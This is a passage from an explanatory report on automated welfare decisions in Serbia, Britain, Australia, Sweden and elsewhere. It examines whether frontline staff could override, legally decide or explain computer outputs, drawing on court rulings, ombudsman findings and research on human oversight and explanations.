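- Others said they were reluctant because the ministry could now monitor everything the centres did, and they feared punishment for using their discretion. Staff at one centre said this discouraged them from making their own decisions even when they thought the registry was wrong.
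- Amnesty International also found social workers who did not know how to correct wrong information, or were unsure how to deal with a notification at all.

All three practical limits appear here within a single system, and a claimant might have heard the same sentence from each group.

The Ministry of Labour rejected this account and denied that the system involved any automation. It told Amnesty International that the registry only flags discrepancies and that decisions are the "autonomous responsibility" of social workers. According to the Oman Observer's *The poorest miss out in digital system*, the government has also described the Social Card as merely a "legal source of facts".

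The two sides may partly be talking about different powers. The ministry claims only that social workers can decide cases, not that they can correct the data. By law, the registry is the authoritative source for their decisions, and a claimant who disputes a figure must get it corrected in the database it came from. This leaves social workers little to decide when the dispute is entirely about that figure. Social workers told Amnesty International that they investigated flagged cases but often deferred to the registry even after establishing that it was wrong, partly because they could not change its contents.

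Social workers had more discretion before the registry. One explained that when the records showed several cars registered to someone in extreme poverty, staff used to assume the owner had sold them for scrap. In 2023, Dinko's family of nine lost its assistance because of two cars registered in his father's name in 2013 and 2016. The cars had never worked, and the family had sold them years earlier, but his father did not know he had to deregister them.

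The ministry's position on training also undermines its claim, because it said social workers did not need to know how the system worked to do their jobs. It also said the income data were "100% accurate", although the tax authority had given one claimant proof that it had made a mistake. If the ministry tells social workers that the data cannot be wrong, and they believe it is watching them, they are unlikely to test how much autonomy they have.

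The ministry did rely on that autonomy when a case went wrong. In February 2023 a human rights organisation paid 20,000 dinars into the bank account of a woman Amnesty International calls Mirjana, to help with her daughter's funeral. The registry flagged the donation as income and she lost her assistance. She won her second appeal that November. The ministry disputed most of her version of events and blamed "a social worker error", but Amnesty International, which had seen her complete file, stood by its version.

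If the ministry was right about Mirjana, her social worker could have disregarded the donation, and any colleague who says notifications cannot be overridden is mistaken. The ministry would still be responsible for failing to train them properly. If the social workers were right, the software did not allow the override that the ministry described. Settling the question would require a demonstration of the software and a count of how often staff had continued payments after a red notification, but the ministry has published neither.

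The registry did help some people. The ministry says the registry produced 106,838 notices in its first year telling people that they could claim additional support. A social worker who acted on one of these notices had no reason to override the system.

### Two wages in one month

Sometimes no frontline official can change the outcome, however well trained or brave. A dispute over universal credit in Britain shows what "nobody can" may mean.

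Universal credit counts earnings over an "assessment period", a month that starts on the same date each time. Suppose a woman's period runs from the 28th of one month to the 27th of the next, and her employer pays her on the 28th. If the 28th is a Sunday, the employer pays her on Friday the 26th instead. Two wages then fall in one period and none in the next, although her monthly pay hasn't changed.

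In an invented example of the effect, her maximum award and her wage are both £1,000 a month. The calculation ignores the first £400 of her wage (the work allowance), and each pound above that reduces her award by 55p (the taper).

| Assessment period | Wages counted | Deduction | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | £1,000 | 0.55 × (£1,000 − £400) = £330 | £670 |
| Month with both wages | £2,000 | 0.55 × (£2,000 − £400) = £880 | £120 |
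| Month with no wage | £0 | £0 | £1,000 |

She receives £1,340 in benefit over two normal months, but £1,120 if both wages fall in the first month and none in the second. The £220 difference is one allowance multiplied by the taper (£400 × 0.55). The allowance reduces the deduction only once in the month with both wages, and she has no wage to use it on in the other month. Her benefit also falls to £120 for one month, which may do more immediate damage than the £220 loss.

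Four working claimants, Danielle Johnson, Claire Woods, Erin Barrett and a woman named Stewart, took the Department for Work and Pensions to court over this problem. Meers calls the problem an arbitrary consequence of the computer system's design in *Fatally upsetting the computer*. The department argued that it could not sensibly change its automated system to deal with people in the claimants' position.

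The High Court ruled for the claimants. The department appealed, and in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) the Court of Appeal also ruled for the claimants. Hall explains in *UC and 'double payment' of wages* that the appeal judges disagreed with the High Court about how to read the regulations. They accepted the department's reading, under which both wages counted in the month they arrived, but held that the department's failure to provide another way of calculating these claimants' earnings was irrational. In English public law, a decision is irrational only if no reasonable authority could have made it, which is a demanding test.

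The court's order declared the calculation method "irrational and unlawful" for employees on a monthly salary whose claims began on or around their normal pay day (quoted in Upper Tribunal, 2023).

On the Court of Appeal's view, the official and the software both applied the regulations as they stood. If the department had instead misread its regulations, an alert official might have spotted the mistake. As it was, even a case manager able to override the calculation would have had no rule to justify doing so. A helpline clerk who told Johnson that nobody in the office could count the wages differently would have been right.

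The ministers who ran the department, by contrast, could change the regulations and pay for new software. In the UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2020) debate on 25 June, three days after the judgment, the junior minister Will Quince announced that the department would not appeal. In a written answer to Parliament, the department said the ruling affected "a small minority of claimants in very specific circumstances" and did not require a fix by any particular date.

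On 20 October the secretary of state put new regulations before Parliament. She said in another parliamentary answer that they would let the department move a wage reported by an employer into a different assessment period. For the woman in the example, this would put one wage back in each month and restore the missing £220.

So the department had drawn up a workable remedy within four months of losing. This does not prove that the change was cheap or easy, and a department running a benefit on this scale has good reason to avoid exceptions that staff must handle one by one. But "could not sensibly be changed" turned out to be a judgement about cost and priorities, which the court was entitled to examine and rejected.

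The new regulations did not automatically compensate claimants for earlier losses. When the Labour MP Jonathan Reynolds asked in December whether they would be compensated, the department replied to the UK Parliament by describing what would happen "in future". Some claimants had to keep litigating. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), the Upper Tribunal set aside the department's four 2020 decisions about one claimant and told it to decide them again lawfully. The last was dated 28 November, five months after the Court of Appeal's ruling.

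When a clerk truthfully says "I cannot", the reason is often a choice someone else made. British ministers chose not to make an exception for shifting pay days, and Serbian law made the registry authoritative even over a document the claimant was holding. Such choices can be reasonable, since a ministry that makes overrides difficult may be trying to prevent favouritism. Other obstacles, like the coding fault in Arkansas, are accidents. But a claimant who hears "I cannot" learns only what the clerk is able to do, and the clerk is often the person least able to say whether the obstacle could be removed.

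## Whether staff had the legal power to decide

An official who cannot change a result in the software may still have a legal duty to consider a different one. In other cases, the software allows a change that the official has no authority to make. So a claimant who is told "the computer decided" also needs to know whose decision it legally was.

### Statutes that name a decision-maker

Some legislatures have settled this in statute. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows an officer acting under the authority of the Secretary of State, the minister in charge of benefits, to make the minister's decisions. It also allows "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" to make them. So when software works out a couple's universal credit, "the computer decided" is a fair description of what British law allows. But the decision is still made under the minister's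 power, as a clerk's would be, and any dispute the couple has is with the minister.

Australia has a similar rule. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the secretary of the employment department (the civil servant who runs it) arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Under what lawyers call a deeming provision, each decision is then treated as the secretary's own, even if the secretary never saw the case.

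OPC, which drafts Australia's federal laws, wrote its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) for officials planning new ones. The note describes a usual pattern in which an agency needs express authority in legislation before a computer can make decisions under it, and the legislation must nominate, by position or title, someone who has ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or the head of an agency.

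A claimant will probably never speak to anyone that senior. A helpline clerk who says "it wasn't my decision" may be right, because the clerk may have none of the minister's power to decide. But neither statute makes the computer a separate decision-maker. A British clerk could accurately say "the Secretary of State decided, by computer", which would at least tell the claimant whose decision to appeal against.

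A deeming provision establishes who legally made a decision, but that decision may still be unlawful if nobody exercised the discretion the statute gave.

### Treating an output as binding

The leading English case on officials who don't use a choice the law gives them concerned government grants. In the 1960s the British government could pay grants to companies that bought new equipment, but the ministry in charge refused them for any item costing less than £25. The British Oxygen Company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each and received no grant for them. It argued that the ministry had fettered its discretion, meaning that it had treated its own rule as binding when the law required it to consider the individual case.

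In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords ruled for the ministry. Lord Reid accepted that an authority handling many similar applications would develop a policy, perhaps one precise enough to call a rule. The authority acts unlawfully only if it refuses to listen to an applicant with something new to say, and the ministry had listened.

The legal scholar Marion Oswald applied the English rules on discretion to software that helps officials decide, in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* (2018). The argument about fettering runs as follows:

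1. A statute gives an authority a choice about what to do in an individual case.
2. The authority may adopt a policy to guide that choice, but must remain willing to depart from it.
3. Officials who follow an output every time, whatever the claimant tells them, are applying a policy without exceptions.
4. They have therefore fettered the authority's discretion, and the decision is unlawful even if the output was sensible.

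The third step is the hardest to prove, because it depends on how officials behave when someone objects. A low override rate like the Polish counsellors' would not be enough for an English court to find fettering, since officials might have agreed with the software. Evidence that they had refused to look at a claimant's documents would be much stronger.

An article on welfare benefits in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, argues that a lack of human oversight might also be an unlawful delegation of authority. In its interpretation, section 2 lets computers make decisions but presumes that a person is responsible for their operation. The article also notes that Parliament passed the section long before large language models were in common use.

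One objection to the first step is that a legislature can validly remove the choice, leaving staff no discretion to fetter. If Parliament requires a benefit to fall by 55 pence for every pound earned, a clerk who applies that rate to everybody is doing the job properly. There are good reasons to remove discretion. Housing staff in Boston used theirs to favour elderly white applicants, and a claimant with a fixed entitlement does not have to win an official's sympathy.

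The objection holds where the legislature has removed the choice. It does not help a department that has discretion under a statute but builds its software as though it had none. Courts can also strike down a uniform rule made by ministers, as the Johnson ruling on universal credit showed.

### A letter that nobody had decided to send

An Australian tax case raised the possibility that an official-looking letter might contain no decision. In 2014 a taxpayer named Pintarich owed the tax office a large sum, part of it interest. An officer entered some details into a template system, which produced a letter that the officer did not see before it was sent. According to the letter, the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which included the interest. Pintarich paid it, but the tax office later told him that he still owed the interest.

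In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled for the tax office by two judges to one. The majority, Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The tax office's letter was an outward act, but the officer had never concluded that the tax office should give up the interest, so the tax office had made no decision that could bind it.

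Kerr, the dissenting judge, thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, because it was becoming common for machines to make complex decisions without any human thought. He also thought an agency that issued something in the form of a decision should not be able to disown it later because of what an officer had or had not been thinking.

The majority's view makes some practical sense, since a mistake with a template would otherwise have cost the public a lot of money. But it disadvantages the recipient. Pintarich had only the letter and could not have known what the officer was thinking. The same reasoning could hurt someone who receives a computer-generated refusal, because the agency might reply that there is no decision to appeal.

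The case concerned a faulty letter, not software with authority to decide, and the judges were not applying a deeming provision. Section 6A is such a provision, so a program's decision on a social security payment would count as the secretary's, whatever the secretary was thinking.

A bill on Australia's national disability insurance scheme proposed to go further. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) lists automated administrative decisions among the things the bill would allow. The Human Technology Institute (2026) told a Senate inquiry that the scheme's chief executive would be able to automate many types of decision. According to Feedbagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions*, the wording extended to cases that involve "a state of mind being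 formed", the part of a decision that the majority could not find in Pintarich's letter.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia also has an unusually well-documented case of software that left out a discretion. Unemployed people there must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments to receive income support. Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for those who repeatedly fail to do so. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the computer system. Another agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits and imposes the financial penalties.

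Most people in the scheme deal with a "provider", a contractor that helps them look for work and records their failures as demerits. After five demerits, and two reviews of whether they can meet their requirements, they enter the "Penalty Zone". They lose one week's payment for the first failure there and two weeks' for the second. For the third, they lose the payment altogether, have to reapply and go without money for four weeks.

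An official at Services Australia investigated each of these failures and decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If a third failure had no reasonable excuse, the official recorded it and the computer immediately cancelled the payment. At first this matched the law, under which the secretary "must" impose the penalty.

On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may". Officials now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response to this person's failure. For example, someone might have missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up later the same day.

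Neither agency changed the software or its procedures. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the computer went on cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded the failure, and that the officials did not consider the second question either. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. The department stopped them on 4 July 2024, after 985 cancellations affecting 964 people.

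An official who told a claimant in March 2022 "I have no choice, the system cancels it" would have been right about both the software and the law. By May the software still worked that way, but the official legally had a choice. The official probably did not know this, because the agencies had not updated their processes.

Officials did use their judgement on the question they knew was theirs to decide, which was whether a provider's finding should stand. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024. After speaking to the person, it overturned 27 per cent of the providers' findings, or about 4,900, most often because of a medical condition or confusion about the requirement. Staff who rejected that many findings would probably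 have spared some people cancellation if anyone had told them they could.

Under section 6A, the computer's cancellations counted as the secretary's decisions. This made the secretary responsible for them, but it did not mean that the necessary consideration had taken place. It is also unclear whether software could have done the considering. According to official guidance quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the courts have not clearly settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and agencies should get outside legal advice before automating one.

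### How two agencies missed one word

The error began with a belief that the amendment would bring the law into line with existing practice. DEWR's policy team assumed the department's lawyers knew how automated the process was, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the amendment. The lawyers said the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

Services Australia came close to catching the problem. In an April 2021 email, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting about this and its other questions was "critically important". The agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill was not meant to change any processes and that it understood there would be no effects on Services Australia. The Ombudsman found no record of further objections.

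Later checks also missed it. DEWR tested the software against its own business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that DEWR had tested the software against the Act. A system that correctly applied an out-of-date rule could pass a test against the business rules.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 but didn't stop the cancellations until July, almost ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman's view was that the department had chosen to leave the risk with job seekers rather than bear it itself.

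Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people were 46 per cent of those affected, but on average only 16 per cent of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. An official who had considered these people's circumstances might have found more reasons not to cancel, though the figures do not show that the computer treated them differently from anyone else who reached the third failure.

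By 1 December 2025 the department had recommended compensation in 651 cases, covering roughly two-thirds of the people affected, and had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*, the department repaid people if the original decision had overlooked relevant information in the records. An official who had considered that information might still have cancelled some of the payments, so the share of people for whom a lawful decision would have gone the other way may be a little below two-thirds.

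The framework had other faults. In a review completed in June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte could give no assurance about the system's decisions and found that its logic did not match the law's intent. DEWR paused several more penalties. One applied to people who had not "reconnected" with employment services within four weeks of being told to. The software had used the wrong dates to count the four weeks, so this fault was a miscalculation rather than a lack of discretion. DEWR has also identified 8,659 instances, involving 8,546 people, under a separate penalty for people who lose a job through their own behaviour, and said that such decisions may not have been valid.

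Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, gives the highest estimate of how many people had payments cancelled illegally, at about 310,000. The figure comes from the network's own analysis and appears in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), a joint statement by groups that want to abolish the framework. It is separate from the department's count of 964 people in the narrower group.

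The reconnection cancellations resumed on 26 October 2026. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* says the software now uses the correct dates and notices explain what people must do. Cancellations for persistent failures remain paused, and DEWR expects them to resume in early 2027. Duggan (2026), in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, repeated a government commitment to involve people in key parts of the process and apply discretion where the law requires it. Duggan is the department's secretary, so the law will treat the computer's future decisions as his.

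The 2022 amendments also required the secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards covering fairness, bias and transparency. More than four years later DEWR had a draft, and public consultation on it closed on 28 September 2026. Australia has no general law on automated government decisions, but Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would create one.

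### When a person's involvement counts

An agency can commit to involving people without specifying how much they must do. European data protection law restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An agency might hope to avoid this restriction by having a clerk approve each result.

The EU Court of Justice limited that option in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The EU court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the scoring company would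 escape the rules on automated decisions because the bank made the loan decision, and the bank might be unable to explain how the company had calculated the score.

By the same reasoning, a public agency's risk score could count as the decision if its officials nearly always follow it. The court did not set a percentage, so much would depend on the facts. Poland's employment profiles could plausibly have counted, because counsellors so rarely changed them. But the counsellors also chose most of the answers that went into each profile, which makes the processing look less automatic.

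In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Inside Privacy (2026) quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, as saying the Act replaces a prohibition with "a right of challenge with safeguards". People subject to a significant automated decision must be able to learn about it, respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

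The ICO has looked at how employers apply the test in recruitment. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, it found that many employers believed a person was involved, but the involvement was not meaningful, and it said that rubber-stamping an output was not enough. The person has to be able to influence the outcome. By this standard, a helpline clerk who reads out a universal credit award contributes nothing to the decision, while a case manager who checks the wages and can enter a different amount might contribute enough.

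This test gives an agency a reason to say that its staff make the decisions, because the safeguards for automated decisions then do not apply. Those staff may tell claimants that the computer decides. Serbia's ministry and social workers disagreed in this way about the Social Card. Neither account is reliable on its own, so a regulator would need to watch how officials handle cases.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. Agencies must give them the training and authority to do so. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December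 2027 at the latest. The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a calculation like universal credit's.

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, doubts that such duties work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require. They tend to defer to a tool when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right. If so, an oversight duty does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe and lets an agency adopt it without fixing it. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

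The Australian figures partly support each side. Officials at Services Australia overturned more than a quarter of providers' findings, so people can check effectively when they speak to the claimant and have the authority to disagree. But they were mostly checking what a contractor had reported, not what the computer did next. Although an official was involved in every case, nobody noticed the missing discretion for 17 months, until lawyers outside both agencies read the Act.

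## Why staff could not explain the decision

An official who says "I cannot explain it" can often explain part of it. A claimant who asks why may want to know which rule the agency applied, which facts about her it used, or how the system got from those facts to the result. The official may see one of these on the screen and have no access to the others.

### Three answers to one refusal

In a hypothetical case, a woman asks her council for a grant to replace a broken fridge, and the software refuses her. If she asks why, she could get three correct answers.

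| What she asks about | What an official could tell her |
|---|---|
| The rule | "We help people whose income averaged £1,200 a month or less over the past three months." |
| The facts | "We have £1,150 for January, £1,150 for February and £1,480 for March, an average of £1,260." |
| The steps from the facts to the result | "Your employer paid you a £330 tax refund with your March wages, and the system counts everything on a payslip as income. Without the refund, your average would have been £1,150." |

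She would probably accept the rule and the facts, because she did receive £1,480 in March and £1,260 is over the limit. Only the steps give her something to dispute, which is whether a tax refund should count as income. If the council had recorded someone else's wages, she could have spotted the mistake from the facts alone. The answer a claimant needs depends on what went wrong, and she doesn't know that when she asks.

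Officials' screens usually show the result and some of the facts, and an official can often look up the rule in a manual. The steps the system took to reach the result are more likely to be missing, as they were for universal credit helpline staff and the nurses in Arkansas. The council's clerk might see £1,480 with no sign that it included a refund, read the figure out and believe it explained the refusal.

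### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

*How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity, or reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reached its result. They are secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases instead of following written rules. Burrell discussed systems such as spam filters and credit scores, but all three sources occur in public agencies, and each has a different remedy.

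Where the cause is secrecy, somebody could explain the result but has chosen not to. Poland's profiling tool for the unemployed, for instance, added up points. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (Berman, 2024) points out that an official could explain such a result by showing how the most influential answers affected the total, but only if the government disclosed the scoring, which Poland's did not do. Idaho likewise withheld its care budget formula. Agencies have a reason to keep scoring secret, since people who know how a form is scored may tailor their answers, but secrecy also prevents honest claimants from finding mistakes.

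The main obstacle in Arkansas was a lack of technical knowledge, and even senior staff could not explain the algorithm. A nurse needed training, or the phone number of someone who understood the algorithm, and publishing it would not have helped her much.

Decisions at Sweden's Public Employment Service were hard to explain because the software behind them was complex. In 2020 the agency introduced Prepare and Match, a scheme that offers jobseekers training or guidance from a provider they choose. Software largely decided who could join. A neural network, a type of machine learning model, estimated each jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. The agency had trained it on 1.1 million past profiles, and it used 26 pieces of personal information as well as data about the person's postal area. Other software combined this estimate with how long the person had been unemployed and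 classed them as "too near" to the job market, suitable for the scheme, or "too far away". Berman doubts that even AI experts with full access to the network could work out how it reached a particular estimate.

However, the agency could have used a simpler model, and its choice of a neural network was apparently not a very good one. In the agency's own tests, the neural network was 68 per cent accurate. A basic linear model, which adds up weighted factors, reached 66 per cent, and a small decision tree combined with six linear models reached 74 per cent.

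Denmark's employment service has used a decision tree with only five variables, which an official could print as a flowchart and go through with a jobseeker. In Berman's example, the jobseeker would learn that their 64 per cent risk estimate depended partly on being over 56 and an immigrant from a non-Western country. Some people would find this offensive, but they would know which factors to object to.

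### When the recorded reason is false

Burrell's three sources do not cover a case where the official can see a perfectly clear reason that happens to be wrong.

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development pays Special Needs Grants, usually to people in an emergency who have no other way to cover a cost. 1News' *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* (2026) used documents obtained under the country's freedom of information law to show that the ministry had refused requests for help with food more than 8,000 times in six years with the recorded reason that food was "not an essential need". The ministry used this reason increasingly often over the period.

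The ministry called it an administrative error. Graham Allpress, a general manager, said that some of its categories applied only to certain payments and that staff had selected the wrong one. He added that this did not mean the underlying decision was incorrect.

He may be right about many of the cases. An official could have refused a food grant because the applicant had enough money, then picked the wrong code from a list. But the code would still give a false reason, and a colleague who later took the applicant's call could repeat it in good faith. To find out whether each refusal was justified, someone would have to check the case notes, if the official had written any. A form that hid codes irrelevant to food could have prevented the error.

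Allpress also said staff had used the wrong code in 0.094 per cent of more than 8.5 million applications. That total appears to cover every kind of application, including successful ones, so the percentage does not measure how often people who were refused food grants got a false reason. Nicki Dutton of the Salvation Army said she did not believe an administrative error affecting so many people was reasonable.

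Anyone who heard that food was not essential could see that something had gone wrong. A false but plausible code, such as "income too high", might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### What caseworkers knew about their tools

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reports on a child welfare agency in the American Midwest that served about 900 families. Over eight months, the researchers observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff, including case managers, supervisors and programme directors. Seventeen of the 20 were unaware of the algorithms they worked with every day.

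One of the tools, Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), uses a caseworker's scores for a child's behaviour and mental health to recommend a level of foster care and calculate what the state pays the foster parents. Staff had thought of CANS as an assessment, but when the interviewers discussed it explicitly, all 20 realised that it was an algorithm. One of them said, "We put in the scores, and it generates the rate."

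They also knew how to change the result. Eighteen said that caseworkers gamed CANS by scoring children as more troubled than they were, so that foster parents would get more money. So an official who doesn't recognise the word "algorithm" may still understand a decision quite well. These caseworkers could have told a foster parent exactly why a payment had fallen, which was often because the child had got better.

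Staff had more trouble saying who was in charge of the tool. Seventeen of the 20 could not tie CANS to a particular role or place in the agency. Case managers assessed the children, data specialists tracked the scores, and finance staff approved the payments. A foster parent whose question involved all three groups might have struggled to find one person who could answer it.

The gaming also put false reasons on record, as the wrong codes did in New Zealand. Twelve interviewees recognised that inflated scores led the agency to request services that children did not need. One case manager described therapists asking a child "why are you so sad?" and the child replying, "I'm not sad." A therapist who checked the reason for that referral could have found symptoms that a caseworker had exaggerated to raise a payment.

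The interviews covered only one agency, so the proportions may be different elsewhere. Even so, the findings are a reason not to assume that a record of someone's needs is accurate when money depends on it.

### A letter the caseworker signed but did not write

Swedish employment caseworkers understood less about their tool than the American staff did. For each jobseeker, the screen showed a recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors. Some caseworkers called the system a black box, and one said that "sometimes one cannot really understand what tilts the scale".

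Jobseekers received even less information. A letter admitting someone to Prepare and Match named four factors, such as the person's unemployment history and city of residence. People the agency turned down got written reasons only if they asked. A caseworker signed each letter, which said "we" had made the assessment. But software had generated the reasons from a template, and the agency told caseworkers not to edit them.

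Berman compared these letters with the agency's documents on how the system worked, and found several ways in which they could mislead:

- They did not mention the cut-offs between the three categories. The agency set these partly to keep enrolment within its budget, and adjusted them occasionally. After such a change, the agency could turn away a jobseeker whom it would have accepted a month earlier, and the letter would still describe that person as "too far away" from the job market.
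- They always listed the length of unemployment as the most important factor, even for people who had been out of work so long that it made little difference.
- They named factors without saying what the agency had recorded or which way each factor pointed. Berman imagines a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks, and whose age has reduced the estimated chance of finding work. The agency turns this person away as "too near" to the job market. The letter lists age among the reasons, although age counted in the other direction.

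Even the ranking of the factors was uncertain. The agency produced most of it with a method called LIME, which builds a simple model that imitates the neural network for cases similar to one person's, then measures how much each factor matters in that model. The simple model does not always match the network, and LIME can give different explanations of the same estimate.

A caseworker who told a jobseeker "I can't explain this" was therefore being more accurate than one who read out the letter.

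Berman contrasts these letters with one from Sweden's Social Insurance Agency about a cut in disability compensation. The agency states the rule that half compensation requires a person's capacity for work to have fallen by at least half. It then explains that the recipient has worked 24 hours a week for over three months, which is more than half-time and shows a significant improvement. The recipient could dispute the hours, or argue that managing them does not prove an improvement. A caseworker could explain the letter to someone over the phone without seeing any software.

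Berman analysed the wording of the employment letters but did not ask jobseekers what they understood, so his study shows what the letters left out rather than how many people they misled. It also covers only the first version of the scheme, which the agency replaced in April 2023.

Several of the faults were unrelated to the neural network. The agency could have mentioned its enrolment limits without changing the model. *Understanding the affordances and constraints of explainable AI* similarly found that, in a welfare system, techniques for explaining models could often address only a small fraction of the hazards, and that several major ones would have remained even with a model people could read.

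An agency could use a language model to turn the Swedish list of factors into a much clearer letter, but the model would have no information about the budget limits unless the agency supplied it, and might make up a plausible reason instead. The agency could check for this with made-up cases, by moving a cut-off so that the same jobseeker went from accepted to refused. A draft that then gave the jobseeker's work history as the reason for the refusal would be wrong, because only the cut-off had changed.

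### Why trust is the wrong test

There is experimental evidence that explaining decisions makes people trust them more. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested two kinds of transparency: accessibility, which means people can get hold of the algorithm, and explainability, which means they can learn how it reached a result. The two scenarios were a refused visa application, where officials had little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they had more.

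Explaining the algorithm affected trust more than giving access to it did. The effect partly extended to trust in the human decision-maker, so an official might gain some trust by explaining what the software did. But the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios.

A 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues confirmed that explanations increased trust, but found that access mattered too. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records the outcome as mixed. The benefit of explaining therefore looks fairly solid, but it is less certain that access adds little.

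The content of the explanation may not matter much for trust. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments on software that makes recommendations to people using a police service. One, with 1,005 participants, tested explanations that told people specifically what to do to get the outcome they wanted. The researchers concluded that any form of explanation increased trust, and suggested that people may simply respond to seeing the government make an effort.

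If that is correct, a vague or false explanation could also raise trust. The Swedish letters might have reassured some jobseekers without giving them any facts to check. In the fridge case, a polite clerk who read out the income figures might leave the woman satisfied but still without a grant she may have been entitled to. Telling her about the tax refund might make her angry with the council, but she would know what to put in her appeal.

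A good explanation of a bad decision should reduce trust in the decision. So a better test of an explanation than trust is whether a claimant can use it to find a mistake in the facts, the rule or how the rule was applied to the facts.

A means of challenge can also be valuable without making people more trusting. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a study of attitudes to AI in welfare decisions found that a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust only slightly and left benefit recipients' basic opposition unchanged. That finding is a poor reason to deny recipients a right of appeal, because people who distrust a system have more use for one than people who are happy with it.

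### The right to an explanation in EU law

European data protection law treats an explanation as a means of contesting a decision. The main ruling on this is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

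CK asked how the company had reached this result. It told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit. This explanation contradicted the decision. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not told her enough, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling on the grounds that the company had already complied.

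When CK challenged that refusal, the Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed several items, including the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and other people's scores from the surrounding months so that she could check the result. The court then referred the case to the EU court. In February 2025, more than five years after CK had won, the EU court held that a company must instead explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. A company must provide this explanation even if its system is complex.

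The court also gave two instructions that affected what an agency could tell staff to say. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the score it sent CK differed from the profile that led to the refusal. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret.

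The words "actually applied" rule out a reason that merely sounds right. A letter that doesn't mention the cut-offs, like the Swedish one, would be hard to defend under this standard. The duty falls on the organisation rather than its frontline staff, so a clerk who cannot explain a result has not broken the law, though the agency may have if it can give the claimant no better answer.

The court suggested it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A clerk can easily read out such an explanation, but its usefulness depends on which fact the agency varies. The woman with the broken fridge would learn far more from "you would have qualified without the tax refund" than from "you would have qualified with £60 a month less".

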